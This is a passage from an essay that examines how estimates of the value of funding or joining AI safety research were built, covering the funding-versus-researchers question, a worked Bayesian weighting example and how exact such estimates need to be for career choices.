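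The conversion also assumes more money will produce more researchers. Wiblin wrote in 2017 that technical safety research had a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. If an organisation can afford another post but cannot find a suitable person, another $1.8 million will not produce another career in AI safety. The donation would then be worth less than the formula implies, and a qualified newcomer would be worth more than their salary. Wiblin thought some less conventional groups that could not get academic grants, including MIRI, were still short of money.

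MIRI did not rank first in the students' final comparison. A reader commenting on *Four quantitative models, aggregation, and final decision* thought this was because the students began with a strong expectation that no organisation could do an enormous amount of good. Their estimate for MIRI was so uncertain that it barely changed this expectation.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that charities are usually within a factor of 10 of a typical one, and that a model estimates one charity to be 10,000 times as good as typical, give or take a factor of 1,000. Measured in powers of ten, the spread among charities has a standard deviation of 1 and the model's estimate has one of 3, so the model gets a weight of 1² ÷ (1² + 3²) = 0.1. The combined estimate is 10^(4 × 0.1), or about 2.5 times as good as typical. If the model had divided by a figure for the size of the field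 that was ten times too small, correcting it would lower the combined estimate only to about 2.0, because such an uncertain model gets little weight.

The same reader objected to this result because someone who hears a strong argument for the importance of existential risk for the first time should surely change their mind about where to give, but under this method they hardly would. The objection has some force, because an expectation based on charities with more modest aims may not apply to a charity that tries to prevent extinction. If so, the problem is the starting expectation, and a better count of researchers would not fix it.

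### How exact did the answers need to be?

The people who built these methods claimed very little precision. Dewey and Cotton-Barratt expected the calculator's answers to be within a few orders of magnitude of correct, and Cotton-Barratt was hesitant to take his models' output at face value. 80,000 Hours called its estimates of the benefit of one more person extremely approximate and preferred to use the scores to compare problems. Its scores implied that some problems were 10,000 times more pressing than others, but it doubted this because a very high score might be a mistake.

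Such wide margins of error are a good defence of the $10 million figure, since they are much larger than the difference between $6.56 million and $10.5 million. They are a weaker defence of using one year's spending to value a single donation, because that mistake biases the result in a known direction and is easy to avoid.

Whether a rough answer is useful depends on the decision. Dewey and Cotton-Barratt suggested comparing the estimated chance of preventing a catastrophe with one in 10 billion. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a large influence on the future, so a career with much worse odds is probably a poor use of one person's share of that influence. The worked example for a field of 1,000 gives odds about 140,000 times better than this threshold. If the risk is only 1%, a doubling averts only a hundredth of it, and the field eventually reaches 10,000,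 one more researcher still has about one chance in 69 million of preventing a catastrophe, which is more than 100 times better than the threshold.

The threshold is too low to settle a choice of career, however. It represents an average person's share of influence, and someone able to do AI safety research usually has other options that are much better than average. To choose between AI safety and preventing pandemics, that person would need estimates of the value of each, with errors smaller than the difference between them. If AI safety looked five times as valuable, the error from using the field's present size instead of its eventual size could reverse the choice.
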